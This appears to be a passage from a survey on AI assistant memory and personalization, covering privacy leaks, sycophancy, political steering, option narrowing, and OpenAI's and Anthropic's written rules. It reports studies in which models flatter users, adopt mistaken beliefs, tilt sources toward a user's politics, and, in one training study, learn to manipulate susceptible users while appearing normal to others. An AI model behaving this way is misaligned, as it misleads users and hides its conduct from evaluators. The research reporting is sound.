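Their test closely resembles the hotel email. Each invented user's memory held three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. The assistant answered routine requests about hotels, flights and meals, with an instruction to include only the personal details the recipient needed. Another model then tried to guess the attribute from the reply. The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the attribute or let that model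 guess it on the first try, after subtracting correct guesses made when the same user's memory lacked the sensitive records.

| Model | Named the attribute | Gave it away | Met all the user's stated needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 96.2% |
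| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 94.8% |

A filter that searched for the word "diabetes" would pass every reply from GPT-6.1 Sol, although about a fifth of the cases gave the attribute away. The rate stayed between 21% and 25% at all three levels of reasoning effort.

The guesser was instructed to look for private attributes, so a busy colleague might notice less. A user with diabetes might also be glad of the refrigerator. The test counts a revealing request as a leak unless the memory contained an explicit need that the task had to meet, but the user might still have wanted the request included. Huang and colleagues don't want assistants to stop making such requests. They suggest that the assistant get the user a refrigerator by asking whether the room has one, without mentioning medication.

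### What Claude and Gemini hold back

Anthropic and Google have both set limits on sensitive information, but at different points. By default, Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory, including race, politics and gender identity. Users can turn on a setting that lets Claude save all of these topics, and Claude then shows a notice each time it does. It does not add sensitive facts from earlier chats. Even with the setting on, Anthropic excludes government identification numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and Claude tells the user when it can't save something for this reason.

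Gemini can search a user's email, so it may be able to find a clinic's appointment reminder even if it has no saved memory of it. Google's limit therefore concerns what Gemini does with such data. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) says Google aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks. That would cover the hotel email, where nobody had asked about diabetes. But this is only an aim, and Woodward gives no figures on how often Gemini meets it. Written limits can fail in practice. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asked, yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants.

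Limiting what a model stores, for example by deleting memories, doesn't stop it from making inferences within a conversation. If the woman asks for the hotel email in the same chat as the recipes, Claude can still mention the refrigerator in the email, even though it has stored nothing about her health.

The assistant can also draw the same conclusion again in a later chat. A file on cooking might record that she likes low-sugar meals and asks for carbohydrate counts. These details look like food preferences, so they could pass a rule against storing health data. Huang and colleagues tested something similar by removing the names of conditions from the memory but keeping the surrounding details, such as glucose monitors and insulin listed on a tax record. With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol revealed the attribute in 20.6% of cases, almost the same as before.

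Memories can reveal sensitive information together even when none is sensitive alone. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A third session contains a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. The three items together reveal where the user will be and why, but a check of each item as it arrives would find nothing to block.

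The researchers built 288 such cases and tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model disclosed the full secret while doing an unrelated task in 6% to 14% of the cases, depending on the memory system, and in 23% when it had the complete conversations. It completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial assistants. The comparison of remedies is more useful. With the A-Mem memory system, a privacy instruction reduced disclosure only from 13.9% to 13.2%. Masking personal details eliminated disclosure but reduced task completion from 20% to 5%. A separate model that checked the finished answer also eliminated disclosure, without reducing task completion overall. However, that checker had information about what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

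### Inferred data in European law

The GDPR's definition of personal data can cover what a company's software infers about people as well as what they disclose. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The same article defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests and personal preferences. An assistant that infers from recipe requests that a user has diabetes fits that description well.

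Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, or data revealing religion, political opinions or ethnic origin, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that provided for publishing declarations of interests online. These declarations could name the declarant's spouse or partner. The Court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 covers data from which such a fact can be deduced.

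Two later judgments bear on the possibility that the woman was cooking for her father. In a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21), the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it held that a customer's order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicines are only probably for that customer (C-21/23). None of these cases concerned an AI assistant, but they suggest that a stored note saying "has diabetes" would be health data even if it were wrong. It is harder to say whether the recipe requests themselves are health data, because if Article 9 covers everything from which a capable model could deduce an illness, it may cover most of a person's chat history.

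Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It could cover a lender that automatically rejected someone because of an inferred illness. It normally would not cover recipe suggestions or hotel emails, so Article 9 matters more for everyday personalization.

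An opt-in such as Claude's might support a claim of explicit consent, depending on what the user learns before agreeing. It can't replace consent from the brother with depression, whose health data is also protected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to Articles 4, 9 and 22 in its Digital Omnibus package, so their wording may have changed.

### Remembering an allergy without spreading it

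Some users want an assistant to remember their health needs. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account in weekly meal plans if the user has turned on sensitive topics. Repeating the allergy every week is tedious, and forgetting to mention it could make someone ill. Knowing about the allergy also helps the assistant interpret an ambiguous request such as "easy dinners".

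That is a good argument for storing a fact the user has stated and wants kept, but a much weaker one for storing a diagnosis the assistant inferred from recipes. If a health need seems likely and would change the answer, the assistant can ask about dietary restrictions, and the user can mention gluten or sugar without explaining why. It also helps that Claude tells users when it saves a sensitive fact, so they aren't surprised. But its setting is broad, so someone who turns it on for an allergy also allows Claude to remember their religion and politics. A separate switch for each topic would more closely match what people mean to agree to.

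Permission to store the allergy doesn't determine where the assistant may use it. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a memory system, MilaMem, with and without a rule that it recall only what the task needs. Across 729 tasks, the rule reduced the share of off-limits details that leaked from 35% to 17%. The share of helpful answers fell from 75% to 70%, but the share that were both helpful and leak-free rose from 31% to 46%. When the model was given the whole memory, 95% of its answers were helpful, but 51% of the off-limits details leaked.

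With the rule, answers included 57% of the details they were allowed to use, compared with 63% without it. Selective recall therefore leaves out more of the permitted details, and leaving out an allergy could be serious. An assistant should load the allergy for every request about the user's food and keep it out of requests about anything else.

Wording also matters when the answer goes to someone else. An assistant can order a gluten-free meal for a conference without giving a medical reason. If even discreet wording could reveal something sensitive, Huang and colleagues recommend that the assistant explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending the message. In the hotel case, it could leave the refrigerator out of the draft and ask the woman privately whether she wants to request one.

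## How a profile can steer what a user is told

Information that a user gladly shares can still distort what an assistant tells them. Suppose someone has mentioned that they vote for low-tax parties and later asks, "Would the new tax plan be good for me?" The answer depends on where they live and how they earn money, and the profile may include both. It also includes their politics, which have no effect on what they would pay. An assistant that looks up the country and the job is using the profile to interpret the question. If it also leads with forecasts that a low-tax voter would like, it is using the profile to choose the answer, and the user probably won't notice.

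### Finding the question or choosing the answer

One way to tell helpful tailoring from steering is to imagine that the user had typed the fact from the profile into the request. A vegetarian who asks "Where should we eat tonight?" and adds "I'm vegetarian" would expect a list without steakhouses, so an assistant that remembers this can leave them out too. It should mention that it did so, because the user may be booking for a group. Describing the list as "vegetarian-friendly places" removes most of the problem, since steering depends on the user not knowing that the list was filtered.

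A beginner and an expert who ask how index funds work should get different explanations, perhaps an everyday example for the beginner and a formula for the expert. But both need to know that they can lose money. If the assistant doesn't tell the beginner this because it might discourage them, the two users end up with different beliefs about the same product.

The tax question is harder, because "good" can refer to the user's values as well as their finances. Someone who wants a smaller state may dislike a plan that saves them money. The assistant can address that view directly, as long as it gives the same estimates and main objections it would give a voter on the other side. Imagining that the user had typed the inferred fact helps less here, because a user who did state their politics might want a partisan answer, and would at least know why they got one.

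*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) makes a similar distinction between affective alignment, which concerns tone, such as warmth and hedging, and epistemic alignment, which concerns whether the model adopts the user's beliefs or gives up its own position. Kelley and Riedl argue that personalization should ideally change only the tone. This standard is too strict for the restaurant list, where the profile should change the content, but it is a good one for questions of fact.

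### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement to agree with or flatter the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about the user makes models more sycophantic. They had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" In every case, the forum's members had decided that the person asking was at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

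Each model answered without context, with a student's real chats, and with a memory profile condensed from those chats. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With real chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
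| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, was the only one that neither the chats nor the profile affected significantly. In three of the others, part of the increase did not depend on the user, because unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised the rate, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Unlike the real chats, the memory profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain some of the largest increases.

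*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how often models agreed with user claims that called for correction or qualification. It used 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented person and designed to elicit agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

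A profile of a different person made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. A claim may sound more credible when the profile fits it. But fit can't be the whole explanation, because long personal conversations raised the rate by about two points even when they came from someone else. A matching profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. With a long series of maths and science questions in between, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no context.

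### Keeping the claim and losing the correction

A memory feature can make a model more likely to agree with a user because of what the feature leaves out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated short conversations in which a user insists on a mistaken belief and the assistant politely corrects it. They then asked the model a question that the belief would lead someone to get wrong, and gave it either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation.

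The table covers moral dilemmas on which most people agree. It shows how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer that followed from the user's mistake.

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
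| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% with the whole conversation to 4.3% with Mem0. Models may be less likely to change an answer they can derive than a moral judgement, or they may treat a note about the user's values as a request to apply those values.

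Bensal and colleagues replaced the extracted notes with summaries of many different lengths. The summaries produced less sycophancy than the notes at every length, and shorter summaries did not consistently produce more than longer ones. A short text can evidently preserve what the model needs, so the cause seems to be more specific than "lossy compression", the explanation given in the paper's abstract.

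The notes tended to leave out the assistant's side of the conversation. With Mem0, which extracts mainly what users say, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had firmly challenged the user (42.1%) or agreed with them (43.7%). It dropped to 6.9% when the simulated user admitted the mistake. When the team had Mem0 process the assistant's messages too, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 41.0% to 20.3%, and a summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8%. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions helped less, leaving the rate at 26.5%.

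Accurate memories had the opposite effect. When the user had been right, Mem0's notes led the model to correct about 87% of the moral answers it had first got wrong. The model seems to treat a stored belief as evidence, whether or not that is justified. A better note would record the claim as the user's belief, along with the assistant's disagreement and the reasons for it.

### How the assistant's role changes the effect

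Kelley and Riedl gave nine models invented user profiles listing traits such as age, education and personality, but did not tell the models to use them. GPT-4o mini then compared each answer with one written without a profile, so a result of 50% means no difference.

On requests for personal advice, the personalized answer was rated more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. In moral judgements based on the same Reddit forum, the personalized answers were again warmer and more hedged, but they blamed the user about as often. In debates, where the user simply said they agreed or disagreed, the personalized answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. On factual questions, personalization had no systematic effect on sycophancy.

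Kelley and Riedl interpret the advice result as greater independence. That may be too generous, because more disagreement is an improvement only if the model has a good reason to disagree, and they assigned the profiles at random. A model could challenge a user's account of a quarrel by citing the low agreeableness listed in the profile, even if the person who wrote the question is agreeable.

In ten-round debates with one model, Qwen3 235B, adding the opponent's profile did not significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position. The model did abandon its position significantly more often when rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience, even though an anecdote is weak evidence about most of the policies under debate.

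The moral results are hard to reconcile with those of Jain and colleagues, whose memory profiles made several models more likely to excuse the user. Jain and colleagues tested different models, and their profiles came from real conversations and included the instruction to personalize. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

### Changing the emphasis

An assistant can favor a user's side by choosing which policies, reasons or sources to present first, even if it never agrees with the user. Most of the evidence comes from political questions.

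In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models survey questions on subjects such as immigration and gun control, along with a short biography of the user. All eight models they analysed shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers for liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small effects.

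Wording affected the models' answers even without a biography. When two matching questions differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured emphasis more directly, by looking at which sources six current OpenAI and Anthropic models cited. Hagar asked the models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave them the same ten articles every time, changing only a brief memory about the user.

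| Memory | Effect on the answer's sources |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| Is a Republican | First three sources shifted to the right |
| Is a Democrat | No significant shift |
| Is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No significant shift |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | First three sources shifted to the right, and answers cited a misinformation or conspiracy article 6.3 points more often |
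| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

The shift for Republicans was about the same as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Among individual models, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a significant shift. Sources already leaned left without memory, so there may have been less room for a leftward shift for Democrats.

Most of the increase in citations of misinformation came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited misinformation articles in 54% of answers with the distrust memory and 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited them. Even when an answer cites such an article to criticize it, the assistant has directed a distrustful user to it.

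A user may be glad to see a publisher they like, and that would do little harm if they wanted a recipe. But if they ask about an election, they may assume the first sources are the most reliable, when those sources come first because of a note about the user's reading habits.

In those experiments, the memory stated the user's party outright, but Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, left ChatGPT to infer it. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, liberal or conservative opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, stored either as memories or as custom instructions. When asked for three ways to improve America, the version with conservative instructions recommended finishing barriers at the border, and the liberal one recommended investing in clean energy. The conservative version also included border enforcement in its list of three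 ways to improve the world.

Other answers showed little or no political pattern. ChatGPT's choice of news stories and scientific developments didn't vary with the user's opinions, and it described the effects of climate change in much the same way to everyone. The researchers asked most questions only once in each setting, and the choice of news varied from day to day even for the same account, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

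Jain and colleagues found a similar limit when participants rated how well policy explanations matched their own politics. Giving the model a participant's chats did not significantly change the ratings overall. The match improved only when the model could accurately describe that person's politics, by up to half a point on a four-point scale. Across these studies, users' political views affected the answers much more than their demographics or occupation did. A profile that stores opinions therefore carries more risk of political steering than one that stores a job title.

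*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that answers can follow a user's preference. When the researchers reversed only the preference in a user's profile, for example from favoring A to favoring B, 94.8% of the answers switched sides, even though the evidence about A and B stayed the same. The researchers appear to have started with questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, so ordinary answers would probably flip much less often.

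### Narrowing the options

An assistant can also steer a user by leaving things out. Wang and colleagues paired 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 invented users and pooled the answers into a list of roughly 20 options per request. A language model marked the options that would be useful to each user, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 84% of the time. The table shows what share of the useful options the assistant's answers included.

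| Model | No profile | Profile | Profile and past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 34% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 40% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 37% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 53% | 51% |

The omissions matter even though some people prefer a short list to a complete one, because the same user could have used the missing options, and the chance of losing them varied with gender, age and physical health.

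A relevance check did little to restore them. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to first consider whether it needed the profile and memories raised the share only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% without a profile. The same step worked far better on visible errors, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal remarks from 16 to 91 out of 100.

Wang and colleagues didn't follow users over repeated conversations, where narrowing could build on itself. In an invented example, a user likes Thai and Italian food equally and accepts every suggestion. The assistant starts with one point for each cuisine, picks between them with probability proportional to their points, and adds a point to whichever one the user eats. After ten dinners, every split from 0–10 to 10–0 is equally likely. One cuisine accounts for at least nine dinners in four of those eleven splits, so the chance of this is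 36%. If the assistant had tossed a coin each time, the chance would have been about 2%.

If a user follows an assistant's first few suggestions and eats Thai food, for example, the profile could come to show a strong taste for it that those suggestions created. The user couldn't find the mistake by checking the record, because they really did eat those meals. An assistant could reduce this effect by giving less weight to choices it suggested and by regularly including something the profile doesn't favor.

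### What approval and advertising reward

If people rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings rewards agreement, and a profile helps the model predict what each user will find agreeable. In an extreme example from 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to target them and behave normally with everyone else, so a test on typical users could easily miss the problem.

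Real ratings contain a weaker and less consistent incentive to agree with users. In three large collections of human choices between answers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Some of that agreement was deserved, because the users were right. Where users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Ratings don't always reward flattery, and developers can influence whether they do through whom they ask and how.

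Many developers also use a language model as the judge, with written criteria. When asked to write criteria for "social harmony", Claude Opus wrote some that rewarded answers for avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values, including this one, and it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases. When trained on criteria for the opposite values, it did so in 36.9%. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

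Advertising would add an incentive that doesn't depend on the user's approval. None of these experiments involved advertisements, but Hagar's result suggests that promoting a company might take very little text. One sentence about a preferred publisher moved that publisher into the first three sources in about a third more of the answers, and a company would pay for a similar advantage. A user who asks for "a good pair of boots" couldn't tell whether the assistant had chosen a brand because of their past purchases or because the maker had paid. A profile would also make paid recommendations more effective, since it helps predict which sales pitch will work on that person. Using a user's memories to choose a clearly labelled advertisement would still raise privacy concerns, but it wouldn't change the answer.

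### When adapting an answer helps

Defenders of personalization can reasonably argue that people learn more from familiar examples and a suitable tone. A nurse may grasp a statistical idea faster through a drug trial than through a casino, and someone recently bereaved may take in more from a gentle answer. None of the studies above measured whether users understood more, so they don't rule this out. Wang and colleagues did ask people how useful the answers seemed, and found that larger changes in behavior did not reliably make answers seem more or less useful.

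Researchers have to compare what the answers claim, as well as how they sound, to separate this kind of help from distortion. The moral judgements in Kelley and Riedl's study mostly count as help, because the answers became warmer but blamed the user as often as before. Kelley and Riedl still warn that people may hear constant sympathy and hedging as agreement. The switched answers in Bensal and colleagues' moral dilemmas count as distortion, because changing the tone does not require changing the verdict.

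Wang and colleagues found that adding a profile reduced accuracy by up to 4.3 percentage points on tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge, where each question has one correct answer and the user's identity should make no difference.

Reversing a preference is a good test when there is no single correct answer, because it leaves the user's knowledge and needs unchanged. In the tax case, the assistant could explain the plan with examples from the user's own shop and discuss their objections to a larger state. If the profile listed the opposite party, the assistant might discuss different objections first, but it should give the same estimated tax bill and mention the same risks.

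## Written rules for using what an assistant knows

OpenAI already has a written rule that covers the tax question. In the company's own consumer products, including ChatGPT, personalization should never override any principle above the lowest of the Model Spec's five levels of authority. The principles on honesty, objectivity and sycophancy are all above that level, so a profile may change the tone or length of ChatGPT's answer about the tax plan, but not the estimated bill or the main objections.

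That commitment appears in the version OpenAI published on October 27, 2025. The rules and examples below also come from that version unless another date is given. OpenAI has since revised the document at least three times, most thoroughly on October 29, 2026, and may have reworded or dropped some of the examples.

### Five levels of authority

Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority, and so does every message the model receives. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher authority. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's definitions to a user profile.

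| Level | Who can change the rule | Example | Can a profile change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | Treat people fairly | No |
| System | OpenAI | Obey local law | No |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | Don't give definitive medical or legal advice | No |
| User | The user, by an explicit instruction | Be honest, objective and not sycophantic | No, unless the user asks |
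| Guideline | The user, even by implication | When to ask a question, how formal to be | Yes |

The difference between the last two levels matters most for profiles. The model may set a guideline aside because of contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. If someone has always preferred short answers, it can give a short one without being told again. The model needs an explicit instruction to set aside a user-level rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that standards such as truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants a partisan answer can ask for one, and then knows why they got it.

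One of the Spec's examples also limits how long such a request lasts. A frustrated user says they don't want to hear about both sides. The model agrees to take the user's perspective for the rest of that conversation and adds that the user can ask for the same in future ones. A memory feature that silently saved the request as a lasting preference would go further than the user asked.

OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow its commitment on personalization but doesn't require them to, so an application built on the same model may personalize more freely. The commitment's wording is also hard to reconcile with user-level rules, which users can override through custom instructions, a form of customization. The most sensible reading is that the commitment restrains OpenAI and third parties but leaves users free to openly change the answers they receive.

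A memory's authority is less clear. OpenAI's list ranks messages by their source and has no separate place for memories. If a memory reaches the model as tool output, any instruction in it has no authority by default, although the model can still use it as information. If the software pastes the same words into a system message as plain text, the instruction would by default carry OpenAI's own authority. A note such as "always agree with me about politics" could therefore rank at the bottom or near the top, depending on how an engineer arranged the input.

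In one good approach from OpenAI, a shop's assistant receives a customer's stored preferences for a thank-you at the end of every reply and any shipping discount the customer wants. The developer has told the assistant to let these preferences affect how it writes but not what it does, so it should add the thank-you and refuse free shipping.

### What the examples permit

In the Giants example, OpenAI approves of answering with a roster when the assistant remembers that the user is a San Francisco fan, and marks it as a violation without that memory. In the Rochester example, the violation is asking "New York or Minnesota?" OpenAI doesn't explain why the assistant may guess about Rochester but not about the Giants, though it does say that trivial questions waste people's time and that making an assumption the user can correct is often better. Presumably it also thinks the user is much more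 likely to mean New York than Minnesota, while no single Giants team is likely enough to assume.

For the Valentine's card, the model asks about tone and about special memories or qualities of the husband, because only the user knows the answers. A profile might contain a few of these details, but it describes the user, and the card has to suit the husband.

The example about a nurse concerns a smaller assumption. When a user asks what questions to put to their nurse before a procedure, the model should write "your nurse" rather than "her". The advice doesn't depend on the nurse's gender, so guessing gains nothing, and although most nurses are women, "her" would be wrong for every user with a male nurse. If an earlier message gave the nurse's gender, the assistant could use the matching pronoun.

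Several other examples draw a similar line:

- A user in traditional attire asks on video for dinner recipes. The model should ask about cuisines and ingredients, and not suggest dishes from the culture it infers from the clothes.
- Two students, Mike and Maria, hand in identical proofs. Both should get a 5, and giving Maria 4.5 breaks a root-level rule.
- A user who has said they are based in the United States asks whether all lives matter. The model answers yes and explains the slogan's political history. When someone asks the same question in Korean, without that context, it just answers yes.

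The last of these uses a stated location to infer what the person asking likely means by a phrase, which is the proper use of a profile. The recipe example also has a location of sorts, but it is a guess about culture based on appearance.

OpenAI is strictest about political persuasion, where the model may use a profile to choose topics but not to tailor its arguments. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is interested in AI policy says he is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may choose topics that matter to him, such as AI policy and parenthood, and give the general arguments for the other candidate. It should not craft arguments to persuade him in particular, even though he asked, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be its target.

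In another example, a user on the free plan mentions that money is tight and asks about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may well be enough, since pursuing revenue for OpenAI is not one of its permitted goals.

### Looking things up before asking

OpenAI wants the model to fill gaps from context, files or the web, and to ask the user only if it is still uncertain. This saves time, but it also means the model normally consults personal information first, even when a short question would be enough. The rule is a guideline, so users who would rather answer questions can change it.

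Two root-level rules offer some protection. Under the first, the model should treat web requests that contain sensitive user data as side effects and minimize them. This includes a restaurant search to which ChatGPT adds the user's diet. Under the second, before sharing private information with an outside party, the model should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether sharing is within the scope of the request. The email that asked a hotel for a refrigerator would probably fail this test. However, OpenAI's examples of private information include what the user has provided in messages, files or connected apps, but not what the model has inferred. An inferred diagnosis deserves at least as much protection, and OpenAI would improve the rule by stating this.

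OpenAI asks for more care when the assistant is about to act, since a mistake can then do more harm. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a London business trip through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant lists what it intends to do, including a $4,000 limit and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether this is right. That preference could come from a profile, but the user would still get to check it before any money was spent.

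### The rewrite of October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version built on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people choose and act for themselves, and working with care. OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions.

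The new version addresses memory more directly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the subsection also covers context from tools. He considers this the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT with memory.

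*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules. The 2025 rule against unprompted personal comments, which included the recipe example, was in the style chapter. A general value such as care could lead a model to the same behavior, but developers or critics can test a specific example more easily than a value.

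Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. OpenAI says its examples should often be close to a decision boundary. The old Giants example meets that standard because a single memory changes the right answer. In a harder version, the memory would be two years old or the user would be asking on behalf of a nephew.

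Written rules also describe only how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI tested its models against the Spec and reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are averages over every kind of rule, so a model could score well and still handle memories badly.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies more on judgement than on ranked rules, but it covers many of the same topics. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Rewriting an essay's content would be too liberal if the user asked for better flow, because they probably don't want new arguments.

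Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and standards the user hasn't mentioned. A programmer who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. It should also keep using the same programming language. But Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

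These examples mostly draw on the request and the work in front of Claude. Claude can tell that a programmer wants working code without knowing their age or politics, so unstated goals of this kind are much safer to infer than personal traits. The same instruction becomes riskier once a memory feature supplies months of personal history, because an assistant can always find some deeper goal in a long enough record.

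OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider a user's long-term interests, but their examples handle this differently. In OpenAI's example, a user who is sick of missing promotions plans to quit tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. The model recalls that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income, and raises this before drafting anything. OpenAI marks simply writing the letter as a violation. In Anthropic's example, a user says their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, but the kindest response could still be to fix the code.

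### Inferred age as the hard case

Asking users their age works badly because a teenager who wants unrestricted answers has a reason to lie. This makes age a poor fit for the field's usual advice to ask instead of guessing. Mistakenly treating a 14-year-old as an adult can also be dangerous, which is a worse error than annoying an adult by treating them as 16.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, under these principles the model should refuse to take part in sexualized or violent immersive roleplay, dangerous activities or attempts to conceal harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. OpenAI added guidance on relational interactions with teenagers in August 2026.

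To apply these rules, ChatGPT needs an estimate of the user's age. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. The system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active and how its use changes over time. If the system estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT adds protections against content such as graphic violence and the promotion of extreme dieting. When the evidence is incomplete or uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer version. A misclassified adult can check the account settings and restore full access by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company.

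Much of this inference relies on stereotypes. Little about an individual connects their log-on hours to their date of birth, so the system depends on how teenagers behave as a group. It might mistake an adult student on a school timetable for a teenager.

Many of the mistakes will affect adults, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose leaving a teenager unprotected does nine times as much harm as restricting an adult. The system should then restrict anyone whose probability of being a teenager is above 10%, the point where the two expected harms are equal. If its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten people just above that threshold are adults. A developer could have good reasons to accept that ratio, but it has to expect regular appeals from people who did nothing wrong.

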